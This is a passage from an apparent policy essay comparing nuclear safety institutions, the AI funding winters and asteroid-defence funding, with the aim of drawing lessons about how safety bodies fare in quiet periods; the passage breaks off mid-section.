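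Evidence from within each country is more persuasive than comparisons between countries, because the borders are the same and the politics much the same. South Korea changed its laws after a failure and did better five years later, and Canadian records show particular posts and supplies disappearing. But Canada and the United Kingdom investigated themselves because things had gone wrong, and an auditor who arrives after a disaster will find overdue plans and unanswered recommendations in almost any large agency. Countries that did well rarely publish such reviews. Singapore's 2023 review of its own response, which admitted mistakes over the dormitories, is an exception, and nobody has searched Taiwan's files as hard for similar failings.

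## Nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Reactor operators must report unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures to a regulator as they happen, in good years as well as bad. This leaves a fuller record of quiet years than was available to the COVID-19 inquiries, which had to reconstruct those years afterwards from whatever officials had written down. Nuclear power has also had long lulls, with seven years between the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and almost twenty-five between Chernobyl and Fukushima.

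### What each accident created

On 28 March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted. Nobody was hurt, but President Carter appointed a commission to investigate. According to a 1991 account by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the commission thought that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough, and it told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, kept its legal powers. It also stationed at least two inspectors at every site and opened an operations centre staffed day and night, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*.

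The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across Europe in April 1986. Three years later, the world's nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams from member companies to review one another's plants. Governments took longer to agree on the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Member governments report on their plants every three years and answer one another's questions, but the Convention provides no inspectors or penalties.

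In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. Japan replaced its regulator. The European Union asked its members to test whether their plants could survive extreme floods, earthquakes and power cuts, and the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready.

| Institution or programme | Start | Position in late 2026 |
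|---|---|---|
| INPO | December 1979 | Still inspects and grades American plants |
| WANO | 1989 | Still arranges reviews between operators |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Adopted 1994, in force 1996 | Governments still report every three years |
| European stress tests | 2011–2012 | Finished, but a 2014 directive requires a joint review of one safety topic at least every six years |
| US back-up equipment programme (FLEX) | March 2012 | A 2019 rule makes the equipment permanent |
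| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | September 2012 | Still decides whether reactors may restart |

The survival of all these institutions is only weak evidence that lulls were well used. Before 2011 Japan belonged to the Convention, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to WANO. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, far higher than its defences could withstand. The company asked for more study and had built no new defences by 2011. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the regulator, which sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had let the industry steer it. Even after the accident, governments would not strengthen the Convention much. Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring them to bring older plants closer to the standard of new ones, but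 the United States and others objected, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

### How INPO works between accidents

American plants had INPO as well as the same international bodies. After the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. It described the system as of about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

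The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each site every 24 months with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. The team spends two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. At the plant, inspectors examine maintenance, engineering and training, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. Managers must then explain in writing how they will fix each problem. INPO follows up most closely at the weakest plants, and shares useful lessons with the whole industry without naming the plant.

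After each inspection, INPO grades the plant from one, the best, to five. At an annual conference, INPO's president takes the 26 chief executives into a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a four must immediately explain it to the others. A plant that receives a five must shut down, and INPO last gave that grade in the late 1980s. At dinner, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants with a one. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

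The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. The plants insure one another against damage and lost output through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff may look at the grades at INPO's offices but may not take copies, and it charges the plants with the best grades lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, which none has tried to do.

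INPO is a private body, so it can pay its staff as much as the utilities pay theirs, which a public regulator can rarely do. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or roughly $950,000 per reactor. The utilities shared the budget according to how many reactors they owned.

None of these steps depends on public attention or a legislature. The inspectors come every two years whether or not there has been an accident, and people on loan take the methods back to their own plants. The utilities also have a selfish reason to keep the system going. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support to the fact that they recognize one company's actions affect them all, since an accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor.

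INPO gained much of its authority during a lull. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded poorly to repeated warnings. The NRC then shut the plant, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several senior executives lost their jobs in 1988, nine years after Three Mile Island. INPO could not itself have forced the plant to close, so the episode is stronger evidence for peer review backed by a regulator with legal powers than for peer review alone.

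### The record of shutdowns

An unplanned shutdown, or scram, is when the safety systems or the operators stop a reactor because something is wrong. Most are harmless, but each is a small test of the plant. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gives the number of scrams for every year from 1988 to 2019. The last column below is that number divided by the number of working reactors.

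| Year | Unplanned shutdowns in the US | Per reactor (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 253 | 2.3 |
| 1994 | 145 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2004 | 87 | 0.8 |
| 2009 | 74 | 0.7 |
| 2014 | 59 | 0.6 |
| 2019 | 48 | 0.5 |

Automatic shutdowns were once much more common. The median reactor had 7.3 in 1980, and the whole fleet had more than 500 in 1985, or over five per reactor. Much of the improvement therefore came in the late 1980s and the 1990s, when no American accident was forcing the industry to act. Chernobyl may have added some pressure, although its reactor had a very different design. Progress then slowed. The NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* shows a fall from 0.64 automatic shutdowns per reactor in 1999 to 0.29 in 2008, with a rise to 0.75 in between.

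More serious events also became rarer. The NRC's count of "significant events", such as the failure of safety equipment or a shutdown with complications, fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*, the number has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years.

Regulators care most about core melts. These happen too rarely to judge the risk by counting them, so engineers estimate their probability with models of how equipment can fail. The Nuclear Energy Institute ran the NRC's models for six types of plant, once with failure rates from before the 1990s reforms and once with recent ones. The estimated risk fell by a factor of 4.3 on average. For one common design, it fell from about one in 10,000 per year to one in 69,000. The industry commissioned this work to show that it had become safer, but the analysis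 used the regulator's models and data, and it kept the models fixed so that changes in them could not exaggerate the improvement. The estimates do not cover dangers that the models leave out.

NRC staff also study near misses and estimate how close each one came to damaging a reactor core. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how they reviewed the 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024, set aside 141 and analysed the other 24. An estimate such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of core damage makes it harder to treat a near miss as proof that the plant was safe.

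### Other reasons for the improvement

Reliability also makes a reactor more profitable. At a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $960,000 in sales for each day it is idle. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* (2026), an unofficial tally, reports that reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to full power after a scram, or rapid shutdown, over the last five years, so a single shutdown could cost several million dollars. That is more than most reactors' yearly share of INPO's budget. The typical American plant produced 62.7% of its possible output in 1980 and 93.4% in 2018, and owners would have wanted much of that gain even if nobody had feared another accident.

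Catherine Hausman tested one version of this explanation. Starting in 1999, price-regulated utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices and so lost money whenever a reactor stopped. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at the rest and found that safety improved after the sales. Her summary for LSE (2014) lists fewer unplanned power changes and fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses for workers, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* disputes the result for unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what it describes as errors in data and method, it found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009.

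Whoever is right, the sales cannot explain most of the improvement, because unplanned shutdowns had already fallen by about two-thirds between 1988 and 1999. Other causes are harder to rule out. Many reactors were new in the 1980s, and crews learn a plant's faults in its first years. The NRC had also tightened its rules. Researchers cannot isolate INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members, because every American nuclear utility belongs. Jeff Place of INPO gave the utilities' own staff most of the credit in an American Nuclear Society interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

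Critics also question whether outsiders can trust the grades. INPO shows a plant's assessment only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers and to the insurer, on the theory that people admit more in private. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has at times faulted INPO for lax inspections and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Devanney, a blogger, instead thinks the big utilities control INPO and have let it become a bloated monopoly that ignores cost.

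INPO shares some of what it finds with the regulator. The two meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. In 1990 an NRC employee accompanied an inspection of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin and could meet the team and read its reference documents. But the public cannot check whether low grades predict trouble. In about 2010, 80% to 90% of plants held one of the top two grades, which may mean that the industry was very good or that the grading was generous.

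### Davis-Besse and other signs of decay

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly and relied on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

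The leak at Davis-Besse had gone on for years, while INPO kept inspecting the plant and the owner's staff cleaned off only some of the acid deposits. In late 2001 NRC staff, worried about cracked nozzles at similar plants, drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December, but then let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced the decision. Congress's auditors found in 2004 that the NRC had considered the owner a good performer and had relied on inaccurate information about the plant.

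Davis-Besse shows how a safety body can decay while its budget and statistics look sound. The number of significant events across the fleet was then near its lowest ever. A good record can also reduce scrutiny, because regulators send fewer inspectors to plants that score well. The NRC introduced its current scoring system in 2000, with thresholds that about 95% of plants would have met in 1997 and 1998. By the end of 2019 every operating plant was in the top category. A system that puts every plant in the top category is little help in finding the next Davis-Besse, although the inspectors at each site may still notice things that the scores miss.

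Research is easier to cut than inspection because years can pass before anyone notices the loss. The NRC's research spending fell for much of the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2001 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency listed major test facilities and programmes in danger of closing. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* proposes cutting reactor research again and giving nothing to a university programme that received $12.4 million in 2026.

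The rules that followed Fukushima weakened after eight years. The NRC had asked plants to recalculate the floods and earthquakes they might face, and some results were worse than the plants' designers had assumed. Its staff drafted a rule that would have made owners protect their back-up pumps and generators against the newly estimated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement, leaving the NRC to address the new estimates in reviews of individual plants. The equipment itself stayed compulsory, so plants are better prepared than in 2010, but less well than the NRC's staff had recommended.

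### The American regulator in 2026

Since 1990 Congress has made the nuclear industry pay for most of the NRC's budget. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency must recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget, or 84%. Annual charges on licence holders bring in $630.6 million, and hourly charges for work such as reviewing applications bring in the rest. Taxpayers cover tasks that Congress or the NRC has excluded from the fees, including some security and international work.

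Fee funding, an obvious option for AI regulators too, may not protect an agency in a lull. A finance ministry saves little by cutting a fee-funded agency, but Congress still sets the NRC's budget each year, and the companies that pay the fees have a reason to want it smaller. The NRC's request for 2027 is $79.1 million below its 2026 budget. Taxpayers would save $16.5 million of that, and licence holders $62.7 million.

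The NRC's 2027 budget request would pay for 2,606 full-time posts, 18.2% fewer than in 2018. That is an average loss of about 2% a year, but the cut in 2027 alone would be 7%. The budget would be 4.8% smaller than in 2018 before inflation, and probably more than a quarter smaller after it. The agency's size has followed its expected workload more closely than the public's fear. It was largest around 2010, before the Fukushima accident, when it had almost 4,000 staff because it expected applications for a wave of new reactors that mostly never came.

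The agency has also lost experienced staff to resignations. Its 2026 budget has about 121 fewer posts for direct safety and licensing work, mainly because staff accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid resignation or left for other reasons. The standard hourly fee rose from $318 to $337 because there were fewer people to share the overheads. Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and would replace them with interns and fellows, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

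Congress had changed the agency's direction before these cuts. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to charge developers of advanced reactors a lower hourly rate. The commissioners responded to the act in January 2025 by rewriting the agency's mission, which is now to protect the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear energy. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months, to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and for existing ones within 12, and to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

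By December 2026, much of this had taken effect or soon would. The NRC finished its first new licensing framework for reactors in decades in March, and fixed caps on its service fees took effect in August. In October it let companies reuse test data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense had sponsored, though it said it would still review their applications independently. In November it set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. It also published a rule that month narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years or routinely examine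 applications to extend the lives of old plants. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections first.

Neglect might explain a slow loss of staff, but not a president's order to remake an agency. The order better fits Jones and Baumgartner's theory that an institution is in most danger when politicians start paying attention to its field again. Demand for electricity, including from AI data centres, drew their attention back. The reformers also have a reasonable argument. According to the order, the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two new reactors have begun commercial operation since then. When reactors aren't built, more electricity comes from fuels that pollute the air. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest American operator, said when the order was signed that companies were answering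 "silly questions", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

The operating record has not worsened so far. NukeWorker had counted 19 unplanned shutdowns in 2026 by early June, or about 45 a year, close to the 2019 figure. Safety could still decline later, because staff cuts take time to affect plants. At Davis-Besse, acid ate into the reactor lid for at least four years before anyone found the hole.

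### Japan's regulator and its restarts

Japan's reform after Fukushima was partly meant to end the conflict of interest that a parliamentary commission had criticised. Legislators moved the regulator out of the industry ministry and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) as an independent statutory commission. From 2013 the NRA enforced new standards that required stronger defences against earthquakes and tsunamis, and every reactor had to meet them before it could restart. In 2014 the NRA absorbed a technical support body, which roughly doubled its staff.

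Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has been slow and strict about restarts. According to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant* (2026), 15 of the country's 33 reactors are back in service, fifteen years after the Fukushima accident. In November 2024 the NRA rejected a restart under the new standards for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

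Political support for the reforms has weakened more than the regulator has. The government's energy plans had promised since 2014 to depend on nuclear power as little as possible. In February 2025 the government dropped that phrase and said it would make maximum use of existing plants, partly to supply AI data centres, according to an overview on the news site Nippon.com, *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). A May 2023 law had already changed the 40- and 60-year limits on a reactor's life, according to the site's *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025). Time that a reactor spent shut down for safety reviews no longer counts towards the 60 years. The industry ministry now decides on extensions, while the NRA checks the condition of ageing reactors. One of the NRA's five commissioners voted against the change.

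In January 2026 TEPCO restarted Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first reactor to restart since the Fukushima accident. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026) describes a seawall 15 metres above sea level, back-up power sources and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions. TEPCO has spent almost 1.2 trillion yen, about $7.4 billion, on the plant's safety since 2011. It halted the unit twice after alarms before beginning commercial operation in April. TEPCO could replace equipment faster than it could rebuild experience. The reactor had been shut for nearly 14 years, and the plant's superintendent told CNA that half of those working at Unit 6 had never worked at an operating plant.

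In January 2026 it also emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, which it wanted to restart. The NRA announced in July that the company had tried to cover up evidence after an investigation began. In September Chubu's president and chairman resigned and the company withdrew its application. The NRA can evidently still keep a reactor shut, even when the government wants more of them running. But the safety review that Japan created because of Fukushima depends on data that the companies supply, and Chubu was willing to falsify it.

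## What the AI winters did to research funding

Nuclear inspectors always had working reactors to examine, and utilities paid most of their costs. AI researchers had no such steady income in the field's first decades. They depended on a few government sponsors, mostly military, who expected useful machines in return. Many of these sponsors lost patience in the AI winters of the mid-1970s and around 1990. The usual explanation is that researchers promised too much, but budgets, letters and official reviews from the time only partly support this.

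### The verdict on machine translation

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of selected Russian sentences into English. Over the next decade the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for attempts to translate whole scientific papers. By late 1963 the agencies wanted independent advice, and the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC's report, concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and that none was "in immediate prospect".

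After eight years of work on machine translation, the Georgetown team still needed people to correct its program's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a test with physics texts, people who read uncorrected machine output scored 29% lower on comprehension and read 21% more slowly than people who read a human translation. One program printed every possible meaning of an ambiguous word, so readers had to work through phrases such as "earth/land/soil".

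ALPAC also doubted that the government needed the machines. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect program could not have saved more than that. The committee estimated that agencies had spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts the figure for American research nearer $12–13 million, partly because much of the military money seems to have paid for computer equipment.

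Pierce wanted sponsors to keep supporting the wider subject. Colleagues at the Academy feared that they would not, so he added a statement recommending $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. Machine translation itself received little further funding. In 1967 Nelson found only a few American institutions still working on it. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, and researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in it. A verdict on one application had damaged the reputation of a whole line of research, much as talk of a scaling wall in 2024 and 2025 led some people to dismiss AI progress in general.

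Sponsors had begun to leave before the ALPAC report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown received no money after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. The report gave the agencies a public reason to finish withdrawing. Even then, Wayne State University continued its project until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

### Military rules and a British review

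In the United States, the next pressure on AI funding came from the Vietnam War. Senator Mike Mansfield thought the Pentagon was out of control and wanted it to concentrate on its main business. In 1969 Congress adopted his amendment, which barred the Department of Defense from funding research without a "direct and apparent" military use. Congress repealed it the following year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002).

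A rule meant to discipline military spending affected AI because the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972), paid for most US AI research. The rule gave officials a reason to promise more. Lawrence Roberts, then head of ARPA's computing office, later recalled that the agency's submissions to Congress on AI emphasised possible impact over theory.

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, applied the policy strictly. For every proposal, he asked how he would measure success and what the milestones were, and he decided that many AI programmes were too unfocused to fund. Applied work rose from about 40% of the computing office's budget at the start of the 1970s to 58% in 1980. Heilmeier also held the office's total budget flat while prices rose by about 6% a year.

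Funding for Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Stanford barely fell when the rules tightened around 1970, although DARPA demanded more reports and more tangible results, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of federal funding from National Academies Press. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes Heilmeier's tenure as DARPA director as the first prominent example of a recurring pattern, in which war, austerity or a director's preferences narrow the agency's idea of what is useful to the armed forces.

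British researchers faced a more direct attack. Critics of the field had plenty of material. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its American founders, had predicted that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". Twelve years later, machines were nowhere near this, and Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he presented his review as that of "a lay person" after two months of reading. He approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but dismissed the attempt to unite them in a general science of intelligence. He was particularly critical of robotics.

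The Lighthill review was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the archives that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about cost. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. If Haigh is right, officials already wanted to cut the funding and used AI's broken promises to justify it.

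The council published replies alongside Lighthill's review in 1973. In one, Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote that he basically agreed with Lighthill. But when Needham and a colleague reviewed British AI in 1982, they recommended a significant increase in Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. Membership of the AI special interest group in the main American computing society grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. These figures measure interest rather than money, but the group's membership would be unlikely to almost triple if the field were severely short of funding. Haigh thinks that the American cuts hurt a few prominent laboratories most, and that researchers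 from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs on which histories of the field relied.

### A speech programme without an agreed test

The best-documented American cut of the period was to DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme. Roberts started the programme in 1971, hoping for a computer that could understand any speaker and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers recommended a smaller goal of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five.

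When the five years were up, HARPY, a program from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to the modest goals and may have exceeded them. Nobody could settle whether it had met them, because DARPA and the researchers had not worked out at the start exactly how to test the programs. Some of DARPA's managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years. Roland and Shiman write that Heilmeier cut speech research drastically because it had missed its benchmarks, but whether it had missed them was never settled.

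The speech researchers found other employers. James and Janet Baker had joined the programme as students at Carnegie Mellon, where they treated speech as a statistical problem while most of their colleagues were trying to teach computers about grammar and meaning. The Bakers worked at IBM and then at a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon before founding Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997, 21 years after DARPA stopped funding the programme, their company released dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

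DARPA returned to speech research in 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to judge the results. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran yearly evaluations on common tasks and materials. AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory took part alongside DARPA's contractors. Everyone could see which methods worked, so the best ones spread quickly. However, critics thought the tests also narrowed the range of methods people tried.

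The yearly speech tests are an ancestor of today's AI benchmarks, and in 2023 the American government chose NIST as the home of its new AI safety institute. The ALPAC committee found that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, designed an experiment to measure it. Hutchins credits the experiment with great influence on later evaluations. In both cases, a dispute over whether AI worked led people to develop better ways to test it.

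### Strategic Computing and the expert-system boom

In the early 1980s, fear of Japanese competition brought research funding back. Japan had begun its Fifth Generation project, partly to build computers that people could address in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. These programs imitate a specialist's judgement by applying rules that engineers write from interviews. He claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

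In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. It promised the armed forces an autonomous land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a battle management system for the navy. The table uses federal figures reproduced by National Academies Press. The second column of figures is the difference between AI spending with and without Strategic Computing.

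| Year | Federal AI funding ($ million) | Part from Strategic Computing | DARPA's basic AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 49 | 22 |
| 1985 | 157 | 63 | 34 |
| 1986 | 252 | 116 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 92 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 115 | 36 |

Federal spending on AI was still growing in 1988, although the commercial market had started to fail and DARPA had abandoned its most visible project, the autonomous land vehicle, at the end of 1987. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (*Communications of the ACM*) that speech recognition progressed well but other parts of DARPA's programme disappointed. Some of the research proved useful later, including work at Carnegie Mellon that became a foundation for self-driving vehicles.

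Strategic Computing declined partly because of disappointment, but also because the Reagan administration cut budgets and DARPA's leaders had found a new priority in high-performance computing, for problems such as weather modelling. Roland and Shiman write that these leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The cuts that followed are harder to trace, because DARPA spread its AI work across several programmes. Its information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

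Companies suffered sooner than government laboratories. Several had sold Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. The market collapsed when Sun Microsystems and others improved their general-purpose workstations so quickly that customers no longer needed the special machines. The Lisp machines worked as promised, so overpromising explains little of this failure.

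Customers gave up on expert systems mostly because of the upkeep. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, claimed that a system for configuring customers' orders and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even if each cost $100,000 a year, which is a guess, the total would have been about $6 million, so the systems probably paid for themselves. But a smaller company would have needed its own specialists, whom the boom had made scarce and expensive, and would have saved much less.

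Expert systems remained in use. Cheaper versions ran on ordinary personal computers, and by the late 1990s businesses were using an estimated 12,000 stand-alone systems. Some users preferred the more modest name "knowledge-based systems."

### How much of the cuts overpromising explains

| Cut | Promise | What researchers or companies delivered | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1960s | Useful English versions of Russian papers | Rough text that readers found slow and confusing | No shortage of human translators |
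| Research at Edinburgh, from 1973 | Steps towards a general science of intelligence | Robots and programs for narrow tasks | The research council's wish to withdraw |
| Speech understanding, 1976 | A 1,000-word system | One program near or above the goal | No agreed test, and a demand for military uses |
| Strategic Computing, late 1980s | Vehicles and assistants for the armed forces | Better speech recognition, but no usable vehicle | Budget cuts and a new priority |
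| Lisp machines, late 1980s | Fast computers for AI | Fast computers for AI | Cheaper workstations |

Overpromising matters most in explaining the cuts to machine translation and Strategic Computing, where researchers fell well short of what sponsors had paid for, though sponsors also had other reasons to withdraw. Missed promises seem to have made a programme easier to cut, but the timing often depended on other factors, such as a tight budget or a new director.

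In South Korea, funding for AI and the number of AI publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, although researchers there were working on the same technology. Disappointment with AI was therefore not enough to cause a winter everywhere. Like expert systems, relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began as an ambitious idea that some people doubted was practical, and university start-ups brought them to market at about the same time. They thrived because ordinary companies could run them, which suggests that expert systems failed commercially because of practical problems as well as hype.

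### What the winters can teach a safety body

The AI winters are a weak guide to what would happen to an AI safety institute in a slowdown. Funders cut research on AI itself, and no public body then had the job of managing its risks. The winters are more informative about two things such an institute needs, skilled people and a reputation for being right.

When funding fell, AI researchers more often changed employers or renamed their work than left the field. Peter Hart had helped build a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. When ARPA's money ran out, he turned to an expert system for geologists, then ran an AI laboratory for the oil services company Schlumberger, and in 1983 co-founded a company. Other researchers carried on with neural networks and statistical methods but called their work machine learning or pattern recognition. In the boom year of 1984, by contrast, anyone with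 a few months of AI experience could find well-paid work. A safety institute might therefore find it easier to hire during an AI plateau, because companies would be competing less for the same people, but only if it kept its budget.

Reputation is harder to recover, though the people who made the promises did not always lose theirs. Simon had also predicted in 1960 that computers would match the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, after that deadline had passed. Feigenbaum's warning about Japan helped to start a boom that later collapsed, and he won the same award in 1994. The field as a whole fared worse, as no AI researcher won it in the years between or from 1995 to 2010.

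People who warn about AI's dangers run a similar risk. If they give a date for a catastrophe and it passes without one, they can lose credibility, and so can colleagues who never made the forecast. Christiano's six-month warning in Mother Jones is an example. He spoke only of a chance, so a calm first half of 2027 would not prove him wrong. But officials who already wanted to cut a safety institute could cite the missed date to justify the cut, as the Science Research Council used Lighthill's review.

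Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, gave a more careful warning at an AI conference in 1984. He described a worst case five years ahead, in which autonomous vehicles and the Japanese project had failed, start-ups had closed and nobody could get money for AI. He said some people were calling this an "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a war. McDermott gave a time frame too, but he called the scenario unlikely and listed events that anyone could check. Much of it came true by the end of the decade. Federal spending on AI kept rising for at least four years after he spoke, so few sponsors can have acted on his warning.

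## Planetary defence: steady funding without a disaster

Few sponsors acted on McDermott's warning about AI funding, but astronomers who warned about asteroids eventually had more success. NASA spent about $4 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids in the 2000s and almost $300 million in 2024, although no asteroid had killed large numbers of people in the meantime. This looks like the best counterexample to the panic-neglect cycle.

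Large strikes are rare enough to make neglect tempting. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), an object more than 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, hits the Earth about once every 5,000 years. The chance of such a strike during a minister's three-year term is about 0.06%, compared with 14% for the earlier example of a disaster with a 5% chance each year.

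### Two targets for finding asteroids

In 1992 scientists at a NASA workshop concluded that objects more than 1 kilometre across posed the greatest hazard, and that a thorough survey could find most of them within ten years. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars visible through small telescopes. On 3 August, twelve days after the last impact, the House of Representatives' science committee asked NASA to catalogue, within a decade, all such objects that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA opened an office for the work in 1998, and Congress set a target that year of finding 90% of them within ten years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. By 2014 NASA had found about 95%.

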